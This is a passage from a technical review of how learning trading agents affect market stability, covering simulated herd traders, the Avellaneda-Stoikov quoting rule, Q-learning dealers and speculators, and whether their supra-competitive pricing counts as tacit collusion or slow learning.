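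In *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, Aldridge (2026) later worked out what changes when such agents do move the price. A herd-follower that reacts to the last price change sells half its maximum holding after each fall, so it is out of the market after two falls. Its own stress is therefore always brief, but its selling pushes the price down and prolongs stress in the whole market.

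In a simulation with a fixed group of herd-followers, profit-seeking traders could trade with the herd, trade against it or stay out. When 15% of the profit-seeking traders started out trading with the herd, learning reduced that share to about 1%. When 40% did, learning raised the share to 98%, and the average run of falling prices grew from 2.6 periods to 3.6. The outcome depended on the starting share because each trader who joined the herd made joining more profitable for the next.

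Trading against the herd was never profitable. This result depends on the model having no underlying value for the price to return to. In Gufler and colleagues' market, where prices do tend to return, the learners bought low and reduced volatility.

### Do realistic prices show that a market is stable?

Most of these studies judge a simulator by whether it reproduces stylized facts. Aldridge gives a simple reason to doubt that this test is enough to judge stability. Suppose that in one market each return is 1% in the direction of the previous return, plus news with a standard deviation of 1%. In another market, each return is 1% in the opposite direction, plus the same kind of news. In both markets, half of all returns get an extra 1% and half lose 1%, so the distributions are identical, with the same kurtosis and a volatility of 1.4%. But a fall follows a fall 84% of the time in the first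 market and 16% of the time in the second, so a run of falls lasts 6.3 periods on average in the first and 1.2 in the second.

A longer list of stylized facts would rule out both of these markets, because real returns have almost no autocorrelation, while theirs are strongly autocorrelated, with opposite signs. By Aldridge's formula, 27 returns are enough to identify the sign of the autocorrelation correctly 95% of the time if feedback is as large as news, and about 2,700 if it is a tenth as large.

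The harder problem is that very different markets can pass the whole list. Hashimoto and colleagues checked four facts in one-minute returns: kurtosis should be positive, the tail index should be close to 3, the autocorrelation of absolute returns should decay at a rate between 0 and 1, and larger price moves should come with more trading.

| Market | Kurtosis | Tail index | Decay rate | Correlation of volume and price moves |
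|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real shares | 7.79 | 2.96 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Random traders | 1.19 | 3.79 | none | 0.04 |
| Traders switching between two written rules | 10.38 | 2.82 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Learners with identical traits | 12.89 | 3.44 | 1.05 | 0.16 |
| Learners with different traits | 8.65 | 2.99 | 0.92 | 0.16 |

Random traders pass two of the four tests. Two markets pass all four: the learners with different traits, and a market of traders who switch between a rule based on value and a rule based on trends, depending on which has recently forecast better. The learners are closer to the real data on a more detailed measure of distance, though Hashimoto and colleagues had tuned every model to minimize that distance. The two markets might respond quite differently if someone removed a third of the traders or doubled the number of sellers, and the table doesn't show which response would be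 right.

Platt and Gebbie (2016), in *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?*, found the same weakness when they tried to estimate a simulator's settings from real prices. They could recover the settings that describe the exchange but could not determine many of those that describe how traders behave, even though the model reproduced well-known stylized facts. Trader behavior is what a study of learning agents examines. Platt and Gebbie suspected that the order-matching process hides differences in that behavior, in which case better estimation would not help much.

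In Yao and colleagues' results, for example, the untrained networks matched the kurtosis of real one-second returns better than any other group, but their market was the only one where the price fell after a sudden sale and never recovered. A stability test has to disturb the market, as that sale did, and compare the response with real market behaviour. Yao and colleagues compared it with the general pattern of temporary and permanent price impact. A more demanding test would tune a simulator on ordinary days, give it a sale of known size and timing, such as the 75,000 E-mini contracts sold on 6 May 2010, and check whether the price falls and recovers as it did then.

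## Market makers that learn their quotes

In the simulated markets above, how far a sudden sale pushed the price depended largely on how the market makers set their quotes. The usual scripted benchmark for setting quotes is a formula from Avellaneda and Stoikov's *High-frequency trading in a limit order book* (2008), derived for a market maker who wants to earn the spread without holding a large position.

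### The Avellaneda-Stoikov rule

A market maker that holds shares loses money if the price falls, so each further share it buys is worth a little less to it than the market price. The rule first works out this personal valuation:

r = s − q × γ × σ² × (T − t)

Here s is the mid price, q is the number of shares held (negative if the market maker has sold more than it owned), σ is the volatility of the price, T − t is the time left in the trading session, and γ measures how much the market maker dislikes risk. The rule then places the bid and the ask at equal distances on either side of r, with this gap between them:

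spread = γ × σ² × (T − t) + (2/γ) × ln(1 + γ/k)

The first term compensates the market maker for the risk that the price moves while it holds shares. The second balances earning more on each trade against trading less often. It depends on k, which describes how fast trading falls off as a quote moves away from the mid price. With k = 1.5, a quote that is a dollar further out gets only 22% as many trades.

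The table uses Avellaneda and Stoikov's settings (a mid price of $100, γ = 0.1 and k = 1.5) halfway through the session. Over a full session, the price has a standard deviation of $2 in the calm market, as in their simulation, and $4 in the volatile market.

| Market | Shares held | Valuation r | Bid | Ask | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 | $100.00 | $99.25 | $100.75 | $1.49 |
| Calm | 3 | $99.40 | $98.65 | $100.15 | $1.49 |
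| Volatile | 0 | $100.00 | $98.95 | $101.05 | $2.09 |
| Volatile | 3 | $97.60 | $96.55 | $98.65 | $2.09 |

Doubling the volatility quadruples the risk term, from 20 to 80 cents, but widens the spread by only 40%. The effect is larger on a market maker that already holds three shares. Its ask falls to $98.65, well below the mid price, and in a real order book that offer would trade at once with anyone bidding more. If it bought those shares from people selling in a falling market, the rule now makes it a seller too.

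A thinning order book has an even stronger effect on the spread. In Avellaneda and Stoikov's derivation, k halves if every order moves the price twice as far, and the second term of the spread then rises from $1.29 to $2.50. Even a script that re-estimates k during the day without any learning would therefore respond to a thin book by quoting further away, which leaves the book thinner.

Avellaneda and Stoikov simulated 1,000 sessions to compare their quoting rule with a market maker that used the same average spread but always centered it on the mid price. The rule earned an average of $65.0 per session, with a standard deviation of $6.6. The other market maker earned $68.4, with a standard deviation of $12.7, so the rule earned 5% less with about half the risk. In the simulation, the price moved at random regardless of what the market maker did, and no other trader had better information.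 A learned market maker can train in markets where its actions affect the price and some traders know more than it does.

### What a learned market maker can discover

The agent that Cheridito and Weiss trained observes far more than the rule uses. Its state includes the quantities waiting at several price levels, the recent flow of market orders, new limit orders and cancellations, and the queue position of each of its own orders. Its reward is profit minus a penalty proportional to the number of shares it holds.

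At each step, the agent divides a fixed number of lots among market orders, limit orders at several prices, and no order. It can therefore leave the market, and its reward includes no bonus for staying. It trained in three simulated markets. The other traders placed random orders in the first, reacted to the current imbalance between waiting buy and sell orders in the second, and followed a smoothed version of that imbalance in the third. Traders in the second and third markets tend to buy just before the price rises, which hurts whoever sells to them.

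The E-mini market maker described earlier, which makes $12.50 on an ordinary trade and can lose $300 in a fast fall, could learn to stop quoting during fast falls. Suppose it is a Q-learning agent that treats each trade as a separate bet, has a learning rate of 0.1, and estimates that quoting during a fast fall earns $12. One $300 loss lowers that estimate to 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 300 = −$19.20. This is worse than the zero it earns by staying out, so from then on it stays out of fast falls.

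Nine ordinary trades at $12.50 would bring the estimate back above zero, but the agent now makes them only when it explores. If it explores 1% of the time and then chooses between the two actions at random, it quotes in one fast fall out of 200, so it would need about 1,800 fast falls to make those nine trades. One bad loss can therefore affect its behavior for a very long time, whereas a script would keep applying the threshold its programmer chose.

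### Q-learning dealers and informed clients

Market makers lose money to clients who know more than they do. These clients buy when the price is too low and sell when it is too high, a problem called adverse selection. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, studied how Q-learning market makers handle this problem.

In their experiment, a share turns out to be worth either $4 or nothing, with equal probability. A client who wants to buy one share values it at its true worth plus a random amount for personal need, which has a standard deviation of $5 and can be negative. Two dealers who don't know the true worth each name a price. The client buys at the lower price if it is below the client's valuation, and the dealers split the sale if their prices are equal.

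Suppose the lower price is $2.68. The client buys about 60% of the time if the share is worth $4, and about 30% of the time if it is worth nothing. About two thirds of the shares the dealers sell are therefore worth $4. The average share is worth $2, but the average share sold is worth $2.68, so the dealers break even. Economists call this the Glosten-Milgrom price, and the extra 68 cents is the cost of adverse selection. Dealers who understood the game would undercut one another down to this price, or to $2.80 at most, since prices in the experiment move in steps of 10 cents.

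The Q-learning dealers started without this information. Each dealer kept one payoff estimate for each of 139 possible prices, from $1.10 to $14.90, and updated it with a learning rate of 0.01. Colliard and colleagues ran the experiment 1,000 times. In each run, the dealers met a million clients and tried a random price for about 12,500 of them, or about 90 times per price.

Prices fell over roughly the first 20,000 clients and then stopped. Every run ended with both dealers charging the same price, above break-even, and the final price averaged $4.97. The spread, measured from the average worth of $2, was almost $3 instead of 68 cents.

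If both dealers charge $5, each earns 30 cents per client on average. Either could earn 59 cents by charging $4.90 and taking every sale. That gain is hard to detect because seven clients in ten buy nothing at $4.90 and the profit on the others is either 90 cents or $4.90, which gives the profit per client a standard deviation of about $1.35. The rival's price also keeps changing during training. By the time prices have fallen to around $5, the dealers explore too rarely to find out that a lower price would earn more.

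Colliard and colleagues tested the effect of a changing rival by fixing one dealer's price at $5. The other dealer learned to charge $4.90, but this took about 46,000 clients on average. A changing rival therefore makes the problem worse, but learning is slow even against a fixed price.

The size of the mark-up depended on how hard it was to learn from experience:

| Change in the market | Break-even spread | Learned dealers |
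|---|---|---|
| More dealers, up to ten | Unchanged | Spread narrows gradually |
| Clients' purchases carry no information | Falls to zero | Spread narrows, but profit per share sold rises |
| Clients' personal needs vary more | Narrows | Spread widens |
| The share's worth varies more | Widens | Spread and profit per share sold both rise |

Spreads narrow as more dealers compete because undercutting becomes more clearly profitable. A dealer who undercuts nine rivals goes from a tenth of the sales to all of them, a gain that is easier to detect than the doubling from undercutting a single rival. According to Colliard and colleagues, an earlier study of Canadian stocks found the same gradual narrowing as new high-frequency market makers arrived, which standard theory has trouble explaining because two competitors should be enough to make spreads competitive.

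Dealers that learn their quotes charge the largest mark-up when their clients have no private information. Informed clients mostly buy shares that earn the dealer little, so adverse selection makes the dealer's profits vary less, with a standard deviation of $1.35 instead of $1.71. The dealer can then tell more easily that a lower price would be more profitable.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to volatility. The learned dealers charged more for shares whose value varied more, because variable profits are harder to learn from. Dealers have no reason to do this when clients have no private information and dealers are indifferent to risk, as they are here. The Avellaneda-Stoikov rule also widens the spread in volatile markets, but to compensate dealers for risk, and by an amount that anyone can calculate in advance.

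Making the price steps finer can also widen spreads. This happened when Colliard and colleagues reduced the step from $1 to 10 cents, because the dealers had more prices to try and tried each one less often. When the researchers increased exploration to compensate, finer steps narrowed spreads as usual. According to HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026), the researchers' own summary of the work, the dealers might need billions of trades to learn competitive prices, and real markets change too quickly for that.

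### How learned quotes react to trades and to shocks

If a client has just bought a share, the share is more likely to be worth $4, so the dealer should charge the next client more. Colliard and colleagues tested this by sending the dealers two clients in a row for the same share. After a purchase, a break-even dealer would raise the price from $2.80 to $3.40. The learned dealers raised it from $4.80 to $5.80, an increase two thirds larger. If the first client declined to buy, a break-even dealer would cut the price to about $2.20, but the learned dealers hardly changed theirs.

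The cause is again too little practice. At $4.80 only 30% of first clients buy, and the dealers keep separate estimates depending on which of them made the sale. They therefore learn little about undercutting each other after a purchase, and the second client pays a higher price as a result.

In terms of Kyle's model, the learned dealers behave as if λ were too high after a trade. Colliard and colleagues expect part of each of these price moves to reverse later, which would add to short-term volatility in a market with both buyers and sellers. Their own experiment doesn't quite show this. The price offered to the second client has a standard deviation of about 46 cents with the learned dealers, versus about 60 cents with break-even dealers. It varies less because the learned dealers sell less often and don't respond when no sale occurs. But if the dealers also bought shares from clients at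 a similar mark-up, trade prices would jump between a bid and an ask nearly $6 apart, compared with less than $1.50 for break-even dealers.

After training, the researchers also widened the gap between the share's two possible values from $4 to $7 for 1,000 clients. Within a few hundred clients, the dealers had raised the spread from about $3 to a little under $4, although they had practically stopped exploring by then. Each poor result lowered the estimate for their usual price, and after 100 clients the new conditions accounted for about 63% of that estimate. Eventually a higher price had a better estimate.

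When the gap shrank to $1 instead, the spread stayed where it was, though by the break-even formula it should have fallen from 68 cents to about 4 cents. The dealers were earning more at their usual price, which reinforced that choice and gave them no reason to try a lower one. When the market returned to normal after the volatile spell, the spread came down only gradually. A series of short shocks could therefore keep spreads wide for much longer than the shocks last.

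This experiment also contains evidence in the learned dealers' favor. In the volatile spell, the break-even spread more than tripled, from 68 cents to about $2.30, while the learned dealers' spread rose by only about a third. Their usual $3 spread would still have covered their costs. A large mark-up is expensive for clients on ordinary days, but it gives dealers less reason to withdraw from the market on volatile ones.

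Colliard and colleagues suggest that dealers that learn their quotes will charge the most in situations they have rarely encountered, and that this might explain flash crashes. This is still a conjecture, because their experiments contain no crash, and every dealer must quote every client a price, so none can leave the market.

### Collusion or slow learning?

*The Invisible Handshake* (2025), a study of adaptive trading agents, defines collusion as coordination on distorted prices that benefit the algorithms at other people's expense. Explicit collusion needs an agreement, communication or instructions, but tacit collusion can arise without them as each algorithm adapts to the same market.

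Cont and Xiong (2023), in *Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets*, found what they call tacit collusion among dealers that learn their quotes. In their market, clients ask every dealer for a quote. Each dealer sets a bid and an ask that depend on its own holdings, and uses neural networks to learn from its own trades and profits. Cont and Xiong compared the results with a competitive benchmark, in which no dealer can gain by changing its quotes alone, and a collusive one, in which no dealer can gain without making another worse off. The learned spreads settled above the competitive level, although the dealers shared no information.

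These dealers were probably not cooperating in any strong sense. Sellers who collude without an agreement usually keep prices up by threatening to punish anyone who undercuts, which requires observing rivals' past prices. Cont and Xiong's dealers see only their own holdings when they set a quote. Colliard and colleagues' dealers don't condition on past prices either, so the researchers rule out collusion and blame slow learning. Slow learning could also explain Cont and Xiong's result. They began training with each network set to the quotes of a dealer with no competitors, so part of the excess may be left over from that starting point.

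The two explanations call for different remedies. If dealers punish one another, hiding past prices might help. If they learn too slowly, they need to explore more. Colliard and colleagues found that prices became much more competitive when exploration never fell below a minimum, but dealers have little reason to do this. When one dealer in the experiment switched to different learning settings, its profit did not reliably rise, because the rival eventually matched its lower price and both earned less. The next section covers informed speculators, where Dou and colleagues faced the same question about what counts as collusion.

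In Cont and Xiong's competitive benchmark with five or ten dealers, a dealer at the limit of its holdings offers shares below the market price, as with the $98.65 ask in the Avellaneda-Stoikov example. Strong competition among dealers who dislike holding shares makes trading cheap. It can also affect stability, because dealers may pass shares on quickly when they reach their limits.

Dealers can limit this through internalization, which means offsetting one client's purchase with another's sale. *Multi-Agent Simulation for Pricing and Hedging in a Dealer Market*, by Ganesh, Vadori and colleagues, reproduces the benefits of internalization in a simulated market of dealers and investors. Vadori and co-authors later used reinforcement learning to train dealers in a simulated over-the-counter market, where clients trade directly with dealers instead of through an exchange. These dealers learned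 to balance hedging, or trading elsewhere to offset a position, against moving both quotes to attract clients who want the opposite trade.

When a dealer hedges, it passes its client's order on to the wider market, where the order moves the price. If it shifts its quotes and waits instead, it keeps the order off that market but risks a loss in the meantime. A learned dealer might therefore reduce or increase volatility in the wider market, depending on how its reward weighs this risk.

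### Learned quotes in a changing market

The Avellaneda-Stoikov rule assumes that volatility is constant and that orders arrive independently. Zimmer and Costa (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control*, built a simulated order book where neither holds. Orders come in bursts, the typical spread and the price trend vary over time, and volatile periods cluster. The agent chooses the distance and size of its bid and ask, and its orders can move the mid price.

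The reward discourages gambling in two ways. It leaves out part of any gain the agent makes when its holdings rise in value, but counts losses in full. It then converts this adjusted profit to −e^(−γ × adjusted profit), so a loss lowers the reward more than an equal gain raises it. With γ = 1, the reward is −1 at break-even, −0.37 for an adjusted profit of $1 and −2.72 for a loss of $1.

Zimmer and Costa compared the agent's returns and risk with those of the Avellaneda-Stoikov rule and concluded that reinforcement learning can work well in a changing market. But the comparison favors the agent, because the rule is optimal only in the simpler market it was derived for. A trading firm would update the rule's σ and k through the day, and a script that did so would be a harder test.

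*Reinforcement Learning with Hawkes-Structured Networks for Market Making* (Acero, Plank and Zhang, 2026) adds clustered orders to the Avellaneda-Stoikov model. Each market order makes further orders more likely for a while, and in one version the strength and duration of this effect change during the simulation. The standard approach is to estimate the pattern and calculate the best quotes for it, which works badly once the pattern changes. The paper's agent instead keeps several running totals of recent orders that fade at different speeds, and learns from its reward which speeds are useful. It earned more than agents with three kinds of general-purpose neural network, including when the pattern changed.

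These results concern the market maker's income and give little evidence of its effect on everyone else. In Acero and colleagues' model, each incoming order moves the price by a fixed amount whatever the agent quotes, and the agent must keep its quotes within set distances of the mid price, so it can neither cause volatility nor leave the market. Still, the studies make it plausible that a learned market maker can stay profitable through a change that would ruin one using a fixed formula, and a profitable market maker has a reason to keep quoting.

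### Does learned quoting destabilize a market more than a script?

The most worrying possibility is that learned market makers withdraw from the market. Researchers have measured a mild form of this. Colliard and colleagues' dealers widened their quotes when the share's value became more uncertain, and the market makers in Yao and colleagues' simulation did the same when orders became one-sided. None of these experiments measured learned market makers leaving altogether. Cheridito and Weiss's agent is the best candidate for such a test because it is free to place no orders. Researchers could push the price down and record how many of its bids remain. Scripted market makers can leave too, as some market makers did on 6 May 2010, so the test would need a scripted agent in the same market for comparison.

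A second danger is that all the market makers widen their quotes at once, so clients cannot get a better price elsewhere. This happens with learned dealers, since both of Colliard and colleagues' dealers ended up at the same price in every run. It would also happen with scripted dealers, because firms that use the Avellaneda-Stoikov rule with similar settings and the same volatility estimate will widen by similar amounts at the same moment. But the rule narrows the spread as soon as the volatility estimate falls, while the learned dealers took much longer to narrow theirs. This comparison is between two different models, since none of these studies ran both kinds of dealer through the same shock.

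Neither Colliard and colleagues nor Cont and Xiong could measure whether wider quotes lead to more volatility, because quotes in their models don't affect the asset's value. In an order book, quotes would affect the trading price, since a market buy order fills at a higher price when quotes are wider.

Learning could also restore depth. Wide spreads are profitable and attract more market makers, and Colliard and colleagues found that each additional learner narrowed the spread. In Yao and colleagues' market, the price recovered at least partly after a sudden sale, but only when the agents had trained. This evidence favors trained market makers over untrained ones, but a good scripted market maker would be much harder to beat.

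Current evidence suggests that market makers that learn their quotes make trading more expensive on ordinary days and keep it expensive for longer after a shock. It is not yet clear whether they also make prices more volatile.

### Training against an adversary

One remedy is to expose market makers to bad conditions before they trade. In 2020, Thomas Spooner and Rahul Savani turned the Avellaneda-Stoikov model into a game between a market maker and an adversary, both of which learn. The adversary represents other traders who want to profit at the market maker's expense. It influences the market's behavior within set limits and gains exactly what the market maker loses.

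The market maker learned to avoid risk without an inventory penalty in its reward because the adversary already punished large positions. It did better than agents with ordinary training, whether or not the adversary was present, and coped better with errors in its model of the market.

Adversarial training directly addresses the shortage of practice that Colliard and colleagues identified. Crashes are rare in ordinary training data, so an agent's estimates for them are poor, but an adversary keeps steering the agent towards whatever it handles worst. The agent might still learn that leaving the market early is the safest response, which would protect it but empty the order book. Spooner and Savani's model can't be used to test this because its price does not depend on how many orders the market maker leaves waiting. A fuller test would put several such agents in one order book, sell into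 it heavily, and give them a reward that includes the depth left for other traders.

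## Informed traders that learn to trade less

Colliard and colleagues' dealers charged too much because they had too little practice at lower prices. Informed speculators can fail in a similar way, by trading too little on what they know. Dou and colleagues put Q-learning speculators into an extended version of Kyle's market. The speculators held back and earned more than they would have under competition, and prices reflected less of their information. Two processes led to this restraint, depending on how much noise trading there was.

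### The market

In each round, traders deal in a new asset that expires when the round ends, like an option on its last day. Its value is random, with a mean of $1 and a standard deviation of $1. Two speculators know the value exactly, and there are noise traders, as in Kyle's model. A third group, information-insensitive investors, ignores news. They buy ξ shares for every dollar the price is below $1 and sell ξ shares for every dollar it is above $1. Dou and colleagues have in mind retail investors who trade on chart patterns, and institutions that hold contracts to expiry as insurance.

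The market maker sees the combined order flow of speculators and noise traders, knows how the information-insensitive investors will respond to each price, and takes whatever shares are left over. It sets the price to make this sum as small as possible on average:

(shares left over)² + θ × (price − value)²

The first term is the cost of holding inventory and the second is the cost of pricing errors. The weight θ is only 0.1, so in a market with many information-insensitive investors the market maker mostly sets the price at which those investors absorb the order flow. In the main experiments ξ is 500, so a net purchase of 500 shares raises the price by $1, and λ is $0.002 per share. Unlike in Kyle's model, λ hardly depends on how much information the orders carry.

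Suppose the asset is worth $2. The model's formulas give these outcomes:

| What the speculators do | Orders | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 167 each | $1.67 | $55.60 each |
| Act as a cartel | 125 each | $1.50 | $62.50 each |
| One breaks the cartel | 171 and 125 | $1.59 | $69.80 and $51.00 |

In the competitive (or non-collusive) benchmark, each speculator places the most profitable order given the other's order. In the cartel benchmark, the two choose orders that maximize their joint profit. The cartel earns 12.5% more because its smaller orders move the price less, but either member could earn more by placing a larger order while the other kept to the agreement.

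### The experiment

Dou and colleagues replaced both speculators with the Q-learning agents described earlier, which remember only the last round's price and value. The 15 possible orders ranged from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the competitive one, or from 121 to 171 shares in the example. The market maker also learned, by running regressions on the last 10,000 rounds. Each experiment had 1,000 separate runs, and a run ended only when neither speculator's strategy had changed for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

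They scored the speculators' profits with an index that is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the cartel level. When noise orders had a standard deviation of 0.1 shares, the index was about 0.75, which means profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

A score that high doesn't show that the agents have learned to coordinate, because profit changes slowly near the cartel's order. Two speculators who trade halfway between the two benchmarks get 75% of the extra profit, and by the model's formulas, two agents that picked at random from the 15 orders would score about 0.68. Evidence of coordination has to come from how the agents respond when something changes, and that evidence is much stronger in the quiet market than in the noisy one.

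### Low noise: a large price move sets off aggressive trading

Speculators who cannot see each other's orders can still keep a cartel together by watching the price. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, and Green and Porter described it in 1984. In the example, both speculators expect a price of $1.50. If the price is $1.59, somebody has probably bought more than 125 shares, and both respond by trading competitively for a while. A speculator who breaks the cartel gains $7.30 once. If later rounds bring news of the same size, that speculator loses $6.90 in each round of punishment, so two rounds are enough to make breaking the cartel unprofitable.

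The Q-learning agents know nothing about cartels or punishment. Dou and colleagues explain how they arrive at the same behavior:

1. Early in training, both agents mostly choose at random. Large orders do well against a random opponent, so the agents' estimates favor them.
2. As exploration fades, both agents place large orders all the time. They now earn only the competitive profit, and their estimates for large orders sink.
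3. In states where the last price moved only moderately with the value, the estimate for large orders eventually falls below the one for small orders. Both agents switch to small orders and earn more. Small orders keep the price moves moderate, so the same states keep coming back and the estimates for small orders rise further.
4. In states where the last price moved strongly, large orders remain the best choice. Whenever something pushes the price too far, both agents trade aggressively, and this works as a punishment although neither agent has any concept of one.

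To test this account, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise order after training had finished. An order worth 0.25% of a speculator's average order had no effect on the next round. Orders worth 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led the speculators to trade more aggressively in the next round, by similar amounts, and slightly more aggressively in the round after that. The agents may simply have missed the smallest order, which moved the price by about $0.0006, less than the gap between neighboring prices on their grid.

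When one speculator was forced to trade more for a single round, it earned more and the other earned less. In the next round, both traded aggressively and lost profit.

The best evidence is that the punishments disappeared and the index fell to zero when Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the agents' state. The index rose as they made the agents more patient by raising the discount factor from 0.05 to 0.95, as it should if the threat of lower future profits holds the arrangement together.

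However, price-trigger behavior dominated only when noise was very low. The standard deviation of noise orders had to be below about 3 shares, while the speculators' orders averaged more than 100. In Kyle's model, the speculator's orders and the noise traders' orders vary by the same amount. If real markets are close to this, price triggers would rarely work in them.

### High noise: one unlucky trade

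When there is a lot of noise, a speculator can infer little from the last price about what the other speculator did, so price triggers fail. When Dou and colleagues repeated their tests with a noise standard deviation of 100 shares, the agents didn't react to an extra noise order or to a speculator forced to trade more. The discount factor made almost no difference. The speculators still earned more than the competitive profit.

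The explanation is a bias that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Suppose the asset is worth $2, the other speculator always buys 125 shares, and an agent is choosing between 125 and 167. If we ignore future rewards, buying 125 shares earns $62.50 on average and buying 167 earns $69.50. The agent's estimates start out correct, so it buys 167. For simplicity, its learning rate is 0.1.

In one round the noise traders buy 250 shares. The price rises to $2.08, above what the asset is worth, and the agent loses $14. Its estimate for buying 167 shares falls to 0.9 × 69.50 − 0.1 × 14, or about $61. That is below its $62.50 estimate for 125 shares, so it switches to 125. Like the E-mini market maker that stayed out of fast falls after one loss, it now rarely tries the option it dropped. At an exploration rate of 1%, it buys 167 shares about once in 1,500 visits to this state, and it needs two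 average results from doing so to switch back.

If the noise traders had sold 250 shares instead, the agent would have made $153 and raised its estimate to $77.80, which is also wrong. But it would have kept buying 167 shares, and ordinary results would soon have pulled the estimate back towards $69.50. After bad luck, by contrast, the agent stops collecting the evidence that would correct its mistake.

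The agent can also be unlucky with a small order, which would send it back to 167 shares. But the same burst of noise buying costs it $62.50 on an order of 125 shares and $83.50 on an order of 167, so it abandons larger orders more often. With the experiments' learning rate of 0.01, a single trade moves the estimate much less, and it takes a run of unlucky trades to produce the same effect.

If one agent makes this mistake, it loses money. If both do, they trade like a cartel and both gain.

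Each agent in that position is in what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept that Fudenberg and Levine introduced in 1993. Every player does what is best given its beliefs, and its beliefs are correct about the results of what it actually does. They may be wrong about actions it never takes. The agent above is right that 125 shares earn $62.50 and wrong that 167 would earn $61.10, and nothing it normally does will reveal the error. In a Nash equilibrium, the usual standard, no player could gain by changing its strategy alone, whatever it happens to believe. (Dou and colleagues use a close relative of the concept, the experience-based equilibrium of Fershtman and Pakes.)

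They proved that such an equilibrium exists for any amount of noise and any order size from the cartel's up to just below the competitive one. Because the theory allows this whole range, it can't predict how much restraint the agents will learn, and the case for over-pruning depends on the simulations.

The evidence from the noisy market is mixed. In a March 2025 draft, Dou and colleagues reported an index of about 0.7 for two agents with the standard learning rate, but agents choosing at random would have scored nearly the same. With a learning rate of 0.1, the index was about 0.8 and rose as the noise grew, which suggests a bias towards small orders. With a learning rate of 0.001, it fell to about 0.2. Agents that average over more experience therefore get most of the way to competitive trading, but it is unclear how many real trading systems average over that much.

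### Who pays, and what happens to prices

The extra profit has to come from someone. In the noisier markets, much of the speculators' income comes from noise traders:

| Standard deviation of noise orders | Each speculator | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 shares | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 shares | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 shares | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |

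The market maker roughly breaks even in each case. Collusion hardly changes the noise traders' losses, which equal λ times the variance of the noise orders (0.002 × 100² = 20, for instance), because the speculators' restraint hardly changes λ here. So the information-insensitive investors bear the cost of the restraint.

Dou and colleagues also tracked three measures of market quality. Price informativeness is the variance of the speculators' combined orders divided by the variance of noise orders. Mispricing is the average gap between the price and the value. Liquidity is high when the market maker is left with few shares after a noise order. Markets with more collusion had lower informativeness, lower liquidity and higher mispricing, whichever process produced the collusion. As the number of speculators rose from two to nine, informativeness and liquidity improved relative to the cartel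 benchmark, and mispricing fell.

In the model, speculators who both trade halfway between the competitive and cartel benchmarks have an index of 0.75, the value found in the quiet market. An asset worth $2 then sells for $1.58. The mispricing is 42 cents, compared with 33 cents under competition and 50 cents under a cartel, and prices are 23% less informative than under competition.

Liquidity is about 30% lower, but λ stays at $0.002, so a trade of a given size moves the price exactly as far as before and the market is no shallower in Kyle's terms. The lower figure reflects only that the market maker is left with a larger fraction of each noise order, which is still less than one share in a million.

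In a July 2024 draft, Dou and colleagues pointed out a paradox in the quiet market. Speculators can police each other only if prices reveal a lot about their orders, but the restraint this allows makes prices reveal less about the asset. Changes that make prices more informative may therefore encourage restraint that reverses part of the gain.

### What this implies for volatility

The experiments didn't measure volatility, but the model gives a partial estimate. Speculators who trade less on news move the price less, so with an index of 0.75 in the quiet market, the standard deviation of the trading price is about an eighth lower than under competition.

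The lower volatility does little for investors, because it only delays the price movement. When the asset expires, its price jumps to its true value, and the jump is 25% larger on average than it would be if the speculators competed. Someone who holds the asset from before the news until expiry sees the same total change, but more of it comes at once. In a market where companies and lenders rely on prices before expiry, they would have worse information.

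Price triggers add a little volatility. After a large enough noise order, the speculators trade more aggressively for a round or two, so the price responds more strongly to news of the usual size. In the experiments, their orders rose by only roughly 5% on average after the largest shock.

Dou and colleagues suggest another way that collusion could destabilize a market. They argue in their slides that lower market liquidity makes it harder for traders to borrow, which destabilizes the market. They take this link from earlier research and don't test it. Their model couldn't show a crash, because the market maker must always quote a price, each asset lasts for one round, and no trader carries a position into the next. A speculator also can't push a price up now to sell later, which the planning agents in the next section learn to do.

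### Is it collusion?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues rule out any agreement, communication or intent in their abstract. Under Dou and colleagues' behavioral definition, traders collude if they earn more than the competitive profit and each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense.

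By that definition, traders who are simply bad at learning can collude. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that over-pruning may not count as collusion under the stricter definition used in research on pricing software. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that in that field, Abada and Lambin (2023) trace the high prices of Q-learning sellers to poor exploration. "Collusion" seems a fair word for the quiet market, where agents punish deviations, but misleading for the noisy market. As with the dealers, the remedy depends on the cause. Restricting an agent's memory removed the collusion in the quiet market, but Dou and colleagues warn that such limits could make over-pruning worse.

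### Simple tables and modern systems

Real trading systems use far more capable methods than a table of 46,500 numbers, but better methods do not necessarily remove the problem. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites work by Hettich, who replaced the tables of pricing agents with neural networks and got similar results. Dou and colleagues found that giving their agents longer histories of prices and orders strengthened the price-trigger collusion. Researchers have since looked for the same behavior in agents that execute large orders, for instance in *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026).

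Over-pruning is more vulnerable to this objection because it arises when an agent learns only about the order it placed. A trading firm that knows roughly how far its orders move the price can work out after each round what a larger order would have earned. In the example, an agent buying 125 shares would soon calculate that 167 would have earned $69.50 on average and switch back. Banerjee and Szydlowski's learner already updates its estimates for both actions in this way. For pricing agents, the study of endogenous exploration reports a proof that updating every estimate at once prevents collusion.

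Dou and colleagues reply that this requires a model of the market, which may be wrong. That is true, but traders routinely use approximate estimates of price impact, and an estimate would have to be far off to make 167 shares look worse than 125.

### Billions of rounds of training

At one round per second, the shortest run, 20 million rounds, would take more than three years of trading days, and the longest would take thousands of years, so no firm could train this way in a live market.

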